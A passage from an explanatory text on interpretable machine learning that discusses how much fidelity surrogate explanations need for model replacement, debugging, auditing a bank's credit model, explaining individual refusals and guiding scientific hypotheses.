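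Replacing a model without changing any decision is the only use in the table that requires perfect fidelity. Even then, a bank may accept less. If it handles 100,000 applications a year, a replacement with 99.9 per cent fidelity would change about 100 decisions, and retraining the original model on new data might change more. Developers looking for faults can tolerate much lower fidelity, since they can check each suspected fault by running the model, and a false one wastes only time.

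An auditor needs high fidelity on altered records as well as real ones, because a surrogate that matches the model only on real records can be wrong about the district's effect for nearly every applicant. The altered records should still be realistic. Freiesleben and König warn that models fitted to the same data, and equally accurate on a test set, disagree where they had no training data. They argue that, for most purposes, people want to know how a model behaves where it is supposed to be competent. Debugging and robustness testing are exceptions, as is auditing a bank that may have written a separate rule for artificial records.

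Average fidelity is of little use to a refused applicant, who needs the explanation of her own refusal to be true. A method that is right for 99.9 per cent of customers doesn't help her if it is wrong about her. If her explanation is true, she isn't harmed by the method being usually wrong about others.

Scientists can start from a fairly inaccurate explanation because they will test the resulting hypothesis on the phenomenon, not on the model. A surrogate that matched only two-thirds of a network's diagnoses could still draw their attention to a type of cell worth measuring, and they would still need to measure it even if the surrogate matched every diagnosis.
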